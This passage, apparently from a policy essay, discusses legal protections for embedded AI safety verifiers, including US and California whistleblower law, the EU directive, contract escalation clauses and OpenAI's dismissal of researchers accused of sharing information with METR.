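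Whistleblower law only partly protects verifiers. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act shields people from trade-secret liability if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But selling a dangerous model may be legal, in which case this protection may not apply. The Act also doesn't cover warnings to the press, and the developer might still sue for breach of contract.

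California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. An embedded verifier works for a different organisation, so the law probably doesn't protect her from the developer.

The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors as well as employees. It also allows them to go public if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. They would still have to connect the danger to a breach of the Act.

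A contract can fill some of these gaps. It could let the verifier take an urgent finding to a named executive, then to the board, and after a fixed number of days to a specified government body, without liability if the verifier acts in good faith. The warning could identify the model and the type of danger but leave out the instructions. In the defence system, the owner of restricted software can't demand the right to approve the verifier's findings as a condition of access, and an AI contract could contain the same rule for safety warnings.

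A clause that let the verifier warn the public could cause false alarms. A verifier who misread a test could damage a product and alert criminals to a supposed weakness. Sending the warning to a government body first would give other experts time to check it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A verifier also depends on what the developer's own staff feel free to say. OpenAI dismissed three researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The researchers dispute the accusation.

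Outsiders would need to know what the researchers told METR and what OpenAI had authorised them to discuss to judge the case. Either side's position could be reasonable. A verifier's confidentiality agreement doesn't entitle it to everything an employee knows, and a company can't protect its secrets if each researcher decides alone what to share. But METR is bound to protect what developers give it, so telling METR something is very different from telling a competitor.

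Whatever the facts, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. An engineer who knows about them might answer a verifier's unplanned question with "I'll have to check", and lawyers would then decide what the verifier hears. That would remove much of the advantage of working on site. OpenAI has had similar trouble before. In 2024, after press reports, it released most former employees from exit agreements that had barred them from criticising the company.

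The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions protect verifiers from retaliation, but the staff who talk to them need protection too. A developer could give employees a written list of subjects they may discuss with a verifier and a shorter list of subjects they may not. It could promise not to punish good-faith answers about subjects on neither list, and let someone outside the employee's chain of command decide disputes. The verifier should see both lists before it starts and publish as much of them as it can, because readers need to know which questions the staff were not allowed to answer.
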